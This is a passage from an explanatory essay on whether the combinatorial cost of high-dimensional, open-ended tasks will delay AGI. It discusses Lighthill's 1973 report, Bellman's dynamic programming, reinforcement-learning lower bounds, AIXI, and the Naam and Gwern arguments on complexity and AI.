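# Whether the combinatorial cost of higher-dimensional, open-ended tasks will delay AGI

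## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A combinatorial explosion is the exponential or faster growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gains elements or steps. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 joint settings, and thirty have more than a billion. Some people argue that growth of this kind will delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at about the level of a skilled human. If they are right, it should delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) even longer, since an ASI would be more capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad range of tasks. Opponents think this argument wrongly equates the number of possible combinations with the work needed to solve the problem.

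A task's dimension is the number of quantities in it that can vary independently, such as sensor readings, joint angles or successive choices. If each of d quantities can take ten values, the task has 10ᵈ possible cases.

An open-ended task has no list of goals, actions or end states fixed in advance. "Win this game of chess" is a closed task, while "run this shop well" is an open-ended one. Many everyday jobs lie somewhere between. Donald Michie, who founded machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, compared two journeys in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon worked in a world so simple that a few equations covered every configuration of it. A walk to the tobacconist and back is much harder for a machine, because the stairs may be swept, unswept or blocked, the front door open, shut or locked, and the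 weather bright, dull, wet or windy. Those three features alone give 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 situations. Every further feature multiplies the count, and nobody can list all the features. Even so, the errand has a fixed goal, which running a shop well does not.

### How cost can grow with size

The claim depends heavily on how the resources a task requires grow with its size. Under power-law growth, they multiply by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in size, while under exponential growth they multiply by a fixed factor with every unit added. Linear growth, where the resources double when the task doubles, is the mildest common case.

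| Size of task, n | Linear cost, n | Power-law cost, n³ | Exponential cost, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 40 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 80 | 80 | 512,000 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The last two columns are nearly equal at size 10, so a small demonstration may not clearly show which kind of cost a method has.

The "curse of dimensionality", a phrase from Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957), is the exponential growth in the number of sample points needed to cover a space as its dimension rises. If ten points cover a line at a certain spacing, a square needs 100 at the same spacing, a cube 1,000, and a twenty-dimensional cube 10²⁰.

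In *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, a short paper for the RAND Corporation, Bellman (1957) did not conclude that problems with many variables are hopeless. He distinguished three senses in which a mathematician may have "solved" a problem: by proving that a solution exists, by giving an algorithm that finds it, or by giving a feasible algorithm, one that finds it accurately in a reasonable time. His example was a system of 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns. The textbook formula, Cramer's rule, expresses the answer through determinants, each of which expands into 100! terms, or roughly 10¹⁵⁸. A machine that added 10¹⁸ terms a second would need about 10¹⁴⁰ seconds, while only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. Elimination, the method taught in school algebra, solves the same system with about a third of a million multiplications. The huge number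 of terms came from the formula, so someone who looked only at the formula would wrongly conclude that this routine calculation was impossible.

His own method, dynamic programming, shows both the escape and its limits. Suppose a planner has 100 units of a resource to share among ten activities, and knows what each activity returns for each amount. There are about 47 trillion ways to share out the units. Bellman's method builds the answer up one activity at a time:

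F(N, x) = the maximum, over y from 0 to x, of v(y) + F(N − 1, x − y)

Here F(N, x) is the best return from N activities with x units, and v(y) is the return from giving the Nth activity y of them. Whatever the last activity receives, the planner should divide the remainder as well as possible among the others, and has already calculated how to do so in the previous round. Filling in the table for ten activities takes about 50,000 additions, and an eleventh activity adds only about 5,000.

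But if the planner has a second resource, also divided into 100 units, the table needs an entry for every pair of amounts. The work rises to about 265 million additions, and with five resources it passes 10¹⁹. The work for the same method therefore grows linearly with the number of activities but exponentially with the number of resources. A claim that computation grows exponentially with dimension is incomplete unless it specifies the method and the dimension.

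### The Lighthill report and the replies to it

The argument entered science policy in Britain in the early 1970s. The Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the Council published his survey in 1973. Lighthill (1972) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that workers in the field felt let down by twenty-five years of results, and he singled out one general cause, the "failure to recognise the implications of the 'combinatorial explosion'". He used the term for the explosive growth in the number of ways to group the items in a machine's store of knowledge as the store grows.

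Lighthill found the combinatorial explosion in one area after another. Programs that learned to recognise spoken words seemed feasible only for vocabularies about as small as the ten digits. Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in typed English about coloured blocks on a table top, needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation, and Lighthill expected the explosion to hinder any extension to a much wider world. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion rapidly cancelled the benefit of faster computers, which is an early version of the claim that supply cannot keep up. The programs that worked relied on a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, which he took as a setback for the hope of general intelligence. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems with large stores of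 knowledge in the twentieth century.

Bushell (2025), an archivist at the Royal Society, writes in the history *Brain boxes* that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterwards. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, which reproduces the survey and the comments the Council printed beside it.

One of those comments came from Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, who thought the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument against basic AI research. With n alternatives at each of r steps, there are nʳ paths, and no machine can try them all. Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known this for years and had developed heuristics because of it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search but often can't guarantee that the search will succeed. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer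 scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, gave the everyday example of looking for a letter from the Science Research Council in the file with the Council's name on it.

The American computer scientist John McCarthy made the same point more sharply in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He wrote that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, though he granted that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

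Michie called the combinatorial explosion the AI worker's "natural enemy" and gave examples of how far the possibilities can be narrowed. A program that interprets line drawings must label each line as, say, a convex edge, a concave edge or a shadow. One type of junction has about 125,000 possible labellings, but solid objects can produce only about 70 of them. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, started with more than 11 million possible structures for the chemical formula of one ether with twenty carbon atoms. Its stored knowledge of chemistry and a mass spectrum cut these to 22,366, and one further kind of measurement left a single candidate.

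His third case is McCarthy's puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trial and error makes no progress, and it does even worse on a larger board. But the two missing squares are the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. This two-line proof also works on a board with a hundred million squares on each side.

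These replies answer part of the charge by showing that an enormous number of cases need not mean an enormous amount of work. But they don't explain where the knowledge that reduces the work would come from, and in 1973 it came from people. Sutherland admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, and that nobody could know how well heuristics would work with a very large store of knowledge. Lighthill had a point here, because people cannot write out by hand everything a general intelligence would need.

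His forecasts have a mixed record. General learning systems of the kind he doubted did not arrive by 2000. But he also thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach and saw poor prospects for machine translation, and both are now everyday products built on programs that learn from data. He recommended chess as a guide for choosing between his view and the optimists'. The best programs at the time played like good club players, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

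### The modern claim and its opposite

Arguments about AI timelines still cite the combinatorial explosion, usually alongside other limits. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a typical example. It lists a slowdown in chip improvement, exhausted gains from better algorithms, a shortage of training data, the slow pace of experiments, and the unpredictability of the world. The explosion is part of the argument about unpredictability. An AI may make better guesses than people and consider more plans, but it "cannot combat the combinatorial explosion" of ways events may unfold. The essay concludes that AI ability will be capped somewhere near that of a very intelligent person who holds all human knowledge in mind. This is mainly an argument against ASI, and someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI soon.

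Readers of the essay objected that more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn from far less data than present systems do. The writer replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, but agreed that better algorithms probably exist and called that part of the argument the weakest.

Without the other limits, the claim about combinatorial cost comes down to three premises:

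1. General tasks have many dimensions.
2. The cost of handling a task grows exponentially with its dimension.
3. The supply of computation, data and better algorithms cannot keep up with that cost.

From these its defenders conclude that AGI is far off and ASI further.

The opposing claim is that real tasks have a great deal of structure, which an AI system can learn instead of learning every possible case separately. The resources it needs to become competent would then grow slowly, even where the number of cases grows combinatorially. The claim also holds that hardware and algorithms improve exponentially, fast enough to meet any remaining growth in those requirements. On this view, the combinatorial argument is no reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

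The two sides mostly agree on the first premise, and an opponent needs to refute only one of the other two. The second premise may well hold for some tasks and fail for others, however, and since AGI requires nearly all of them, an opponent who targets that premise has to show that it fails for nearly every task.

### How far a growing budget reaches

Even if all three premises sound right, "far off" does not follow until someone puts in numbers. Suppose a task of dimension d costs c × bᵈ, where c is a fixed starting cost and b is the factor that each extra dimension adds. Suppose also that the budget, counted so as to include gains from better algorithms, is B today and grows by a factor g each year. After t years the largest affordable dimension satisfies

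c × bᵈ = B × gᵗ

and taking logarithms gives

d = log(B/c) / log b + t × (log g / log b).

The first term is the dimension within reach today, and the second grows by log g / log b each year. The resources a task needs grow exponentially with its dimension, but the resources available also grow exponentially over time, so the dimension within reach grows linearly.

This example uses a budget that grows tenfold a year (g = 10), a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. If each added dimension multiplies the required budget by ten, reach rises by one dimension a year. If each added dimension only doubles the required budget, reach rises by log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3 dimensions a year.

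Lighthill's remark about faster computers seems half right. With b = 10, doubling computer power adds only 0.3 of a dimension, which someone who saw a single upgrade might well mistake for no gain. But the gains add up as long as the doublings continue.

Whether linear progress is slow depends on how many dimensions remain to be added. Suppose today's systems can manage 10 dimensions, AGI needs 100, and the budget keeps growing tenfold a year. If each added dimension multiplies the cost by 10 (b = 10), reaching AGI takes 90 years. At b = 2, it takes 27. If the cost instead follows a power law, rising with the cube of the number of dimensions, it increases a thousandfold in total and reaching AGI takes three years. These estimates differ only because they assume different cost curves.

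Better methods can help by lowering either the starting cost c or b. Cutting c a thousandfold gives a one-time gain of three dimensions at b = 10, or about ten at b = 2, after which progress continues at the old pace. Lowering b speeds up all later progress. In chess, for example, a typical position allows about 35 moves, so each further move of look-ahead multiplies the work of a full search by 35. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, reduces that factor to about 6 in the best case. The program can then look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation, and every later increase in computation adds twice as much depth as it would without pruning.

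The third premise, "Supply cannot keep up", is false if taken literally for as long as supply grows by a constant factor, because reach keeps rising. It becomes true if growth stops, and very nearly true if supply grows by a constant amount each year, since each new dimension then takes about b times as long as the one before. Someone who holds the third premise is therefore predicting that exponential growth in supply will end too early, or that log g / log b is too small for the number of dimensions left.

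The formula treats b as one number, but b may differ a good deal between kinds of task and may fall as methods improve. The formula also includes only costs that a bigger budget can cover.

Judging the claim requires answering four questions. The first is what grows when a task gains dimensions, which could be the number of conceivable cases or the computation, data and errors of a system that performs the task. The second is how fast that quantity grows. The third is how fast the supply of computation and data grows, and how long that growth can continue. The fourth is how far present systems are from AGI, which may be the hardest to settle because there is no agreed way to count the dimensions that separate them.

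## Working out which quantity grows exponentially

Arguments from the combinatorial explosion usually rest on one enormous number, which can come from at least four different kinds of count. Each count reflects the work required only if every item has to be handled separately.

| What the number counts | Example | Size | Somebody pays for all of it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that cover a space | Ten divisions on each axis | 1,000 in three dimensions, 10¹⁰ in ten | the system has to store or visit each cell separately |
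| Action sequences | A lock with ten choices at each of twelve steps | 10¹² | only one sequence works, and a failed attempt gives no hint |
| Training examples | An arbitrary smooth function of ten inputs, to within 0.1 | about (1/error)^dimension, here 10¹⁰ | the function could be any smooth one, and the system has to be accurate everywhere |
| Combinations of skills | Five skills out of 1,000 | about 8 × 10¹² | practice with one combination gives no help with another |

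A program that looks up its answers in a table needs one entry for every cell. But if neighbouring cells need similar answers, a short formula can replace the table. The program may also never enter most of the space.

How long it takes to find a good enough action sequence depends heavily on what fraction of sequences are good enough. If one sequence in a thousand opened the lock, random guessing would take about a thousand attempts, however many sequences there were in total. Unlike a password, which has one right answer, Michie's walk to the tobacconist can be done in a great many ways.

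The number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs when the learner knows almost nothing about the function in advance. Suppose a function has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any one input. To know the output to within 0.1 everywhere, a learner needs an example within about 0.1 of every point. That takes about ten examples per axis, or 10¹⁰ in total. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. No learning method avoids this, because the function could have a bump in any gap between the examples. But a learner that knows the output is a weighted sum of the ten inputs can find the weights from ten well-chosen examples.

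The amount of practice a system needs depends on how much its skills interfere with each other. A system that can draft contracts, write German and negotiate prices may or may not be able to negotiate a contract in German. With 1,000 skills, if difficulties arise only between pairs, the system has to practise 499,500 pairs instead of 8 × 10¹² combinations of five. If skills combine freely, it has to practise only the 1,000 individual skills. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations after training on only some of them compositional generalisation, and how much of it real systems have is an empirical question.

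### Random trial on a combination lock

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a learner by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. RL theorists have worked out in some detail when the amount of training a learner needs grows with the number of possible action sequences. They call one attempt at a task an episode, and the number of steps in it the horizon, H.

The standard bad case in reinforcement learning theory is a combination lock. In the version described in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the learner moves along a chain of states for H steps and has two actions at each. The good action leads to the next state, the bad one leads to a dead end, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. A learner that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ᴴ, so it needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. Usually taking the action that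 looks best, and occasionally a random one, doesn't help because no action looks better than another before the first reward. With ten actions, as in a harder lock that *PC-PG* (2020) used for experiments, the probability falls to 10⁻ᴴ, which is one in a trillion for twelve steps.

Random trial is this slow because the learner ignores what it saw on the way. Suppose instead that it can see whether each digit moved it forward, and remembers. It tries digits at the first step until one works, failing at most nine times, and then does the same at each later step. Over twelve steps it fails at most 108 times, so it opens the lock within 109 attempts, compared with a trillion for random trial.

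The same idea applies to much more than locks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives an upper limit for R-MAX, an algorithm that deliberately seeks out actions it has not tried. When actions have predictable results, R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the horizon. The twelve-step lock has 13 states including the dead end, so the limit is 13 × 10 × 12 = 1,560 steps. The worst case over all tasks with the same horizon and number of actions is about T × Aᵀ / 2, or 6 × 10¹² steps.

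A learner can also start with shorter locks. *TorsionNet* (2020) gives a bound of roughly A × T³ samples for random exploration if the learner solves locks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn, compared with 2ᵀ if it goes straight to the longest. With two actions and 40 steps, the learner would need about 128,000 samples instead of a trillion.

Practical methods have achieved only part of this. In experiments in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), a standard algorithm with a novelty bonus opened locks of 5 and 10 steps. A method designed to separate the lock's state from irrelevant details in the learner's observations opened locks of every length tested.

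### What the lower bounds assume

The combinatorial argument depends on lower bounds, which show that every method needs many steps, whereas an upper bound like 1,560 steps shows that some method needs few. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved some of the strongest lower bounds in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*.

Their hard case is a tree in which every state above the bottom level offers two actions, each action leads to a new state, and no two paths meet. A tree with H levels has 2ᴴ − 1 states, and one of the 2ᴴ⁻¹ states at the bottom holds the reward. The learner gets no information along the way about which one, so it has to try a large share of them.

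The bound holds even if the learner knows the whole tree and lacks only the location of the reward. The learner may also have a good representation, meaning a short list of numbers for each state from which a weighted sum picks the best action. The number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with H if the length of the list grows with H. Du and colleagues add that almost any way of assigning such numbers to the states of the tree yields a hard problem.

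However, for a learner that estimates the value of each action, the bound is the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2ᴴ, and a term that grows exponentially with the length of the list and the square of its error. The bound is therefore large only when all three are large. Almost any representation may be hard to use in the tree, but the tree is unusual because it has one reward, no partial credit and no two routes to the same place.

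Du and colleagues also describe two cases in which the number of episodes needed doesn't grow exponentially. If the representation predicts the value of every action exactly and actions have predictable results, an earlier algorithm needs only a polynomial number of episodes. A polynomial number is also enough if the learner can watch and imitate an expert. The second case may matter more for AGI, because people have left an enormous record of how they do things.

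### Long tasks with few states

The tree is long and also gains new states at every level, so testing whether length alone makes a task hard requires holding the number of states fixed.

In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) scaled the rewards so that no episode could earn more than 1 in total, and asked how many episodes a learner needs to get close to the best possible result. Two other theorists had conjectured that this number must grow at least in proportion to the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. Wang and colleagues refuted this with an algorithm for which the number grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the horizon. Lengthening the task from 100 steps to 10,000 raises their bound by less than a factor of eight.

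Their algorithm reuses experience by recording what happens each time the learner takes an action in a state. Any other plan that takes the same action in the same state can use that record, so the learner can work out what the plan would have done without running it. It goes back to the environment only when the records are likely to run out. With few states, plans overlap constantly and the same records can be used to evaluate many of them, but in the tree plans barely overlap.

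The result bounds the number of episodes, but longer episodes still contain more steps. It does not limit computation, because the algorithm evaluates a list of plans whose length grows exponentially with a power of the numbers of states and actions. The bound on episodes also rises with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes the bound at least 32 times as large.

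The number of states, like the number of cells, can grow exponentially as a task gains dimensions. The length of real tasks alone therefore gives little support to the combinatorial claim. A stronger argument would be that real tasks have a huge number of states that differ in ways that matter.

These theorems also assume a fixed set of states and a fixed reward, and an open-ended task may have neither. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, agree that random search can run into the curse of dimensionality, but think the bigger problem is choosing what to learn from. Their example is a virtual assistant that could in principle do any digital task. It would have to keep finding out which tasks people want done, and no fixed simulator or dataset contains them all. The bounds on locks and trees don't measure how much work that search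 takes.

### Starting from a good guess

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and reinforcement learning (RL) often rewards only a correct final result. Random guessing would almost never earn that reward, but a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text does not guess at random.

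*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows that if the starting model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of rewarded attempts that training needs grows roughly as 1/α. A model that is right once in a thousand tries therefore needs some multiple of a thousand attempts, and the number of possible answers, 10⁴⁷⁰, does not affect this estimate. If the model does no better than random guessing, the number of attempts can be exponential in the length of the answer. Rewarding each token removes this exponential growth, just as a click does in the lock. The proofs cover a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and each question has exactly one correct answer, so they may overstate the difficulty of questions with many correct answers.

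A learner can also need a lot of computation even when it needs only a moderate amount of feedback. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied coverage, which is roughly how many answers must be drawn from the starting model to get a good one. For a simple class of models, a learner that explores cleverly needs only a moderate number of rewards, even if coverage is very poor. But poor coverage raises the minimum computation the learner needs, up to a limit that depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point.

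A model is more likely to solve a problem if it starts partway through a solution. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the opening of a correct solution and trained it to finish. The model can learn the last steps first, then earlier ones as the openings get shorter. They proved that in the worst case this takes a polynomial number of samples where ordinary RL takes an exponential number. On hard reasoning problems, the method reached the same training reward as the best alternative with half the computation, including the computation used to find the correct solutions. But a model that solves a problem with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to find a correct solution, so the method doesn't help a model whose chance is one in 10⁴⁷⁰.

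### AIXI, the agent that considers everything

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats it as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

AIXI treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis about the world. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its initial weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. As observations come in, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of hypotheses that predicted them well and lower the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the weighted mixture. No other agent gets more total reward on average across these environments, when the average uses the same initial weights.

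AIXI is uncomputable. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains in intelligence. This is because the number of programs and the number of plans to test against each one both grow exponentially with length. There are about 2.2 × 10¹² programs of up to 40 bits, and one more bit doubles that number. With ten actions to choose from, there are 10¹² twelve-step plans to test against each program, and one more step multiplies that number by ten.

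The need for data grows far more slowly than the need for computation. For example, a learner might start with 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, one of which is true, and answer a series of yes-or-no questions by going with the majority of its surviving hypotheses. After each question, it discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the survivors, so the learner makes at most 40 mistakes. The computation grows exponentially with the length of the hypotheses, but the maximum number of mistakes grows only linearly. AIXI is an extreme case of this trade-off. Its prediction method makes fewer mistakes than any other, on average over all computable environments, but requires unlimited computation.

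AIXI's exponential cost is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off. That cost comes from checking every program and every plan, whereas AGI only has to match a skilled human. Genewein and colleagues note that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. Progress has come from making the search more efficient, for example with heuristics and learned estimates of how good a position is.

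### Mistaking the size of a space for the cost of acting in it

The usual mistake is to treat the size of a space as the amount of practice needed to act well in it. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Three actions over 50 steps give 3⁵⁰ possible sequences, and the worst-case formula puts the practice needed at about 10²⁵ steps. Laidlaw and colleagues found that two standard RL algorithms learned to play those 50 steps perfectly in under 1.5 million steps of practice, so the estimate was too high by a factor of more than 10¹⁹.

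They explain the gap with what they call the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps a learner has to search exhaustively before random play is enough to judge the rest. In Freeway it is at most 10.2 steps, because a player who moves at random afterwards still does a little better following a good move than a bad one. When only one sequence of moves earns any reward, the effective horizon is as long as the task and the worst-case formula is about right.

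Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same comparison on 155 short games and grid worlds. For one of the algorithms, the worst-case formula was typically wrong by a factor of 7 × 10¹⁰, and an estimate from the effective horizon by a factor of 31. These figures cover only the environments that the algorithm solved, and in 36 of the 155, neither algorithm succeeded within five million steps. The experiment therefore shows that the number of sequences is a very poor guide to which tasks are easy, but not that most tasks are easy.

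The mistake also turns up in technical work. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) opens by attributing the difficulty of long tasks to the exponential number of possible solutions, then studies how learners that train on nearby goals can reach distant ones. If they can, the difficulty did not come from the number of solutions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of RL for language models, is more careful, noting that a single reward at the end makes long tasks harder to learn from, but that length alone does not imply a universal multiplier.

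A reader can usually spot the mistake by checking the units. The argument counts cells, sequences or possible futures, while the resources a task requires are measured in seconds, examples or dollars. Converting one into the other requires naming a method that handles the possibilities one at a time and explaining why no better method exists. It also helps to test the argument on an easy problem, such as sorting a pack of cards. A pack of 52 has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, yet a standard method sorts it with at most 249 comparisons.

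The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* treats the number of possible futures as a measure of how hard planning is when it says that an AI cannot combat the explosion of ways in which events may unfold. Ten events with ten outcomes each give 10¹⁰ futures, but a planner who can wait and respond to each event makes only ten decisions, because only one future happens. The argument is stronger when someone must commit early and can't change course, although even then many futures may call for the same choice.

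Some problems have no known shortcut. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, a nearly correct key is useless, and for a good cipher nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. NP-hard problems raise a similar worry, because nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case. Anyone who uses the combinatorial argument to conclude that AGI is far off needs to show that much of the work people do is like guessing a key.

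## Judging proofs that AGI is computationally out of reach

In the travelling-salesman problem, the usual example of an NP-hard problem, a salesman has to visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Dynamic programming finds the shortest tour without checking every one, in about n² × 2ⁿ steps. That is about 400 million steps for twenty cities, which a laptop can manage, but about 10³⁴ for a hundred. Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest tour in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

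A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if anyone can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP because anyone given such a tour can add up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, a fast procedure that translates any case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

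Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out less than people often suppose. It concerns the worst case, so a few difficult maps are enough to make the problem hard, even if some method is fast on every map a delivery company will ever use. It also concerns exact answers, so a tour 1% longer than the shortest one counts as a failure. Finally, it is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit, and leaves out fixed multipliers and the number of steps at any particular size. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, although it would be too slow to use even for ten cities.

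### Naam's argument from non-linear difficulty

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* that AI will not suddenly improve itself to godlike levels, because the computation needed to solve most interesting problems grows faster than the problems themselves. Gwern Branwen quotes the argument at length in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's main evidence comes from computational chemistry, where modelling molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods scale as N². He wrote, by analogy, that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

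The 70% figure assumes that a mind of intelligence x takes x² units of work to build and that a designer of intelligence 2 can do two units. That designer can then build a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. But by the same rule, the human team, with intelligence 1, could have built only a mind of intelligence 1, which contradicts the example's premise that the team built a mind of intelligence 2.

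In a follow-up essay, Naam used a more consistent version, in which an entity of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, the first entity must be able to do four units of work, and its creation, twice as capable, can do eight. The creation can therefore build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.8, which is 141% of its own level. The next generations reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4 without passing it. If the difficulty instead grows exponentially, as eˣ, the limit is about 3.1.

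Naam took this convergence to mean that no runaway occurs. But the limit exists only because every generation gets the same time and computation, and he said he had left out new hardware. If each generation had ten times the computation of the one before, intelligence would keep rising under either assumption, by a little over 2.3 units per generation in the exponential case. Gwern adds that an AI could always match itself by copying its own code, and that improvement need not continue forever to matter. Even Naam's quadratic model ends with an AI four times as good at AI research as the team that built the first one.

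The argument also relies on an analogy between designing intelligence and three other problems: chemistry, exact travelling-salesman tours and protein folding (where a learned system, AlphaFold, has since succeeded). Those problems may be hard in this way even if designing intelligence is not. Measuring how much research each improvement in AI takes would be better evidence.

### Gwern's reconstruction and replies

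Gwern turned arguments like Naam's into a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger cases earns only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

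It would follow that AIs will change little, individually or collectively. This conclusion is about AI's impact, and only the first three premises bear directly on whether AGI is feasible.

Gwern replies to the first premise that proofs of NP-hardness concern exact solutions in the worst case, which real tasks seldom require. Researchers have found the shortest tour in travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, where the number of possible tours has more than 11 million digits, they had found a route by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. They could calculate this margin without knowing the shortest tour because a separate method can prove a minimum length for every tour.

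Another example is a program Jussi Rintanen described in 2012 that translated planning problems into logic puzzles. For one problem with nearly a million possible actions, the puzzle had about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without backtracking. These cases are large, so they also count against the second premise.

Sometimes people can change the problem instead. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor.

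Approximation and easy average cases have limits. For some NP-hard problems, getting within a fixed percentage of the best answer is also NP-hard. An opponent can deliberately pick hard cases, and cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. The reply refutes the claim that most tasks are intractable, but some tasks may still be.

Gwern responds to the third premise that complexity classes leave out constant factors. The computation two agents need can grow at the same rate while one runs thousands of times faster, through better code or special chips, and a powerful agent can also acquire more computers. Like any one-time speedup, this helps much more when computation grows as a power of the problem size n than when it grows exponentially. A thousandfold advantage lets an agent handle problems ten times as large if the computation needed is n³, but adds only ten to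 n if it is 2ⁿ.

The fourth and fifth premises leave out how small advantages can decide contests and add up over time. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an extra 1% a year on investments can make a fortune. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If Komodo had a 94% chance of winning each game and there were no draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

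Small advantages don't always grow like this. A slightly better weather forecast, for example, may be worth only slightly more. But the sceptical argument holds only if small advantages stay small nearly everywhere. Sceptics also have to explain why millions of copies of a merely human-level AI would change little, even though copying it requires no progress on hard problems.

Gwern also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To outdo people, machines would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours, not a way to solve NP-hard problems in general. This is probably the most useful reply for judging AGI, because AGI is defined by human performance, and people do their jobs without solving NP-hard problems exactly.

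Genewein and colleagues write that physics and complexity theory will certainly limit an ASI, so it will be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. An ASI within these limits could still be far more capable than any human organisation.

Together the replies defeat the argument as a proof, since it depends on every premise being true. They do not show that better AI is easy to design. Like the replies to Lighthill, they also leave open where the heuristics would come from, since specialists worked for decades on the methods behind the million-city tour.

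### The Ingenia theorem

An AI could learn its heuristics from data, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning is also intractable. Aaronson's reply does not answer them, because human brains show only that running a program that behaves like a person is feasible, while their theorem is about how much computation it takes to find one.

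In the AI-by-Learning problem, a learner can draw samples from a distribution D of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The learner must produce a program, no longer than a given length K, that picks suitable behaviour for new situations. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of suitable ones in situation s, a random choice is suitable with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The program has to do better than that by some margin ε.

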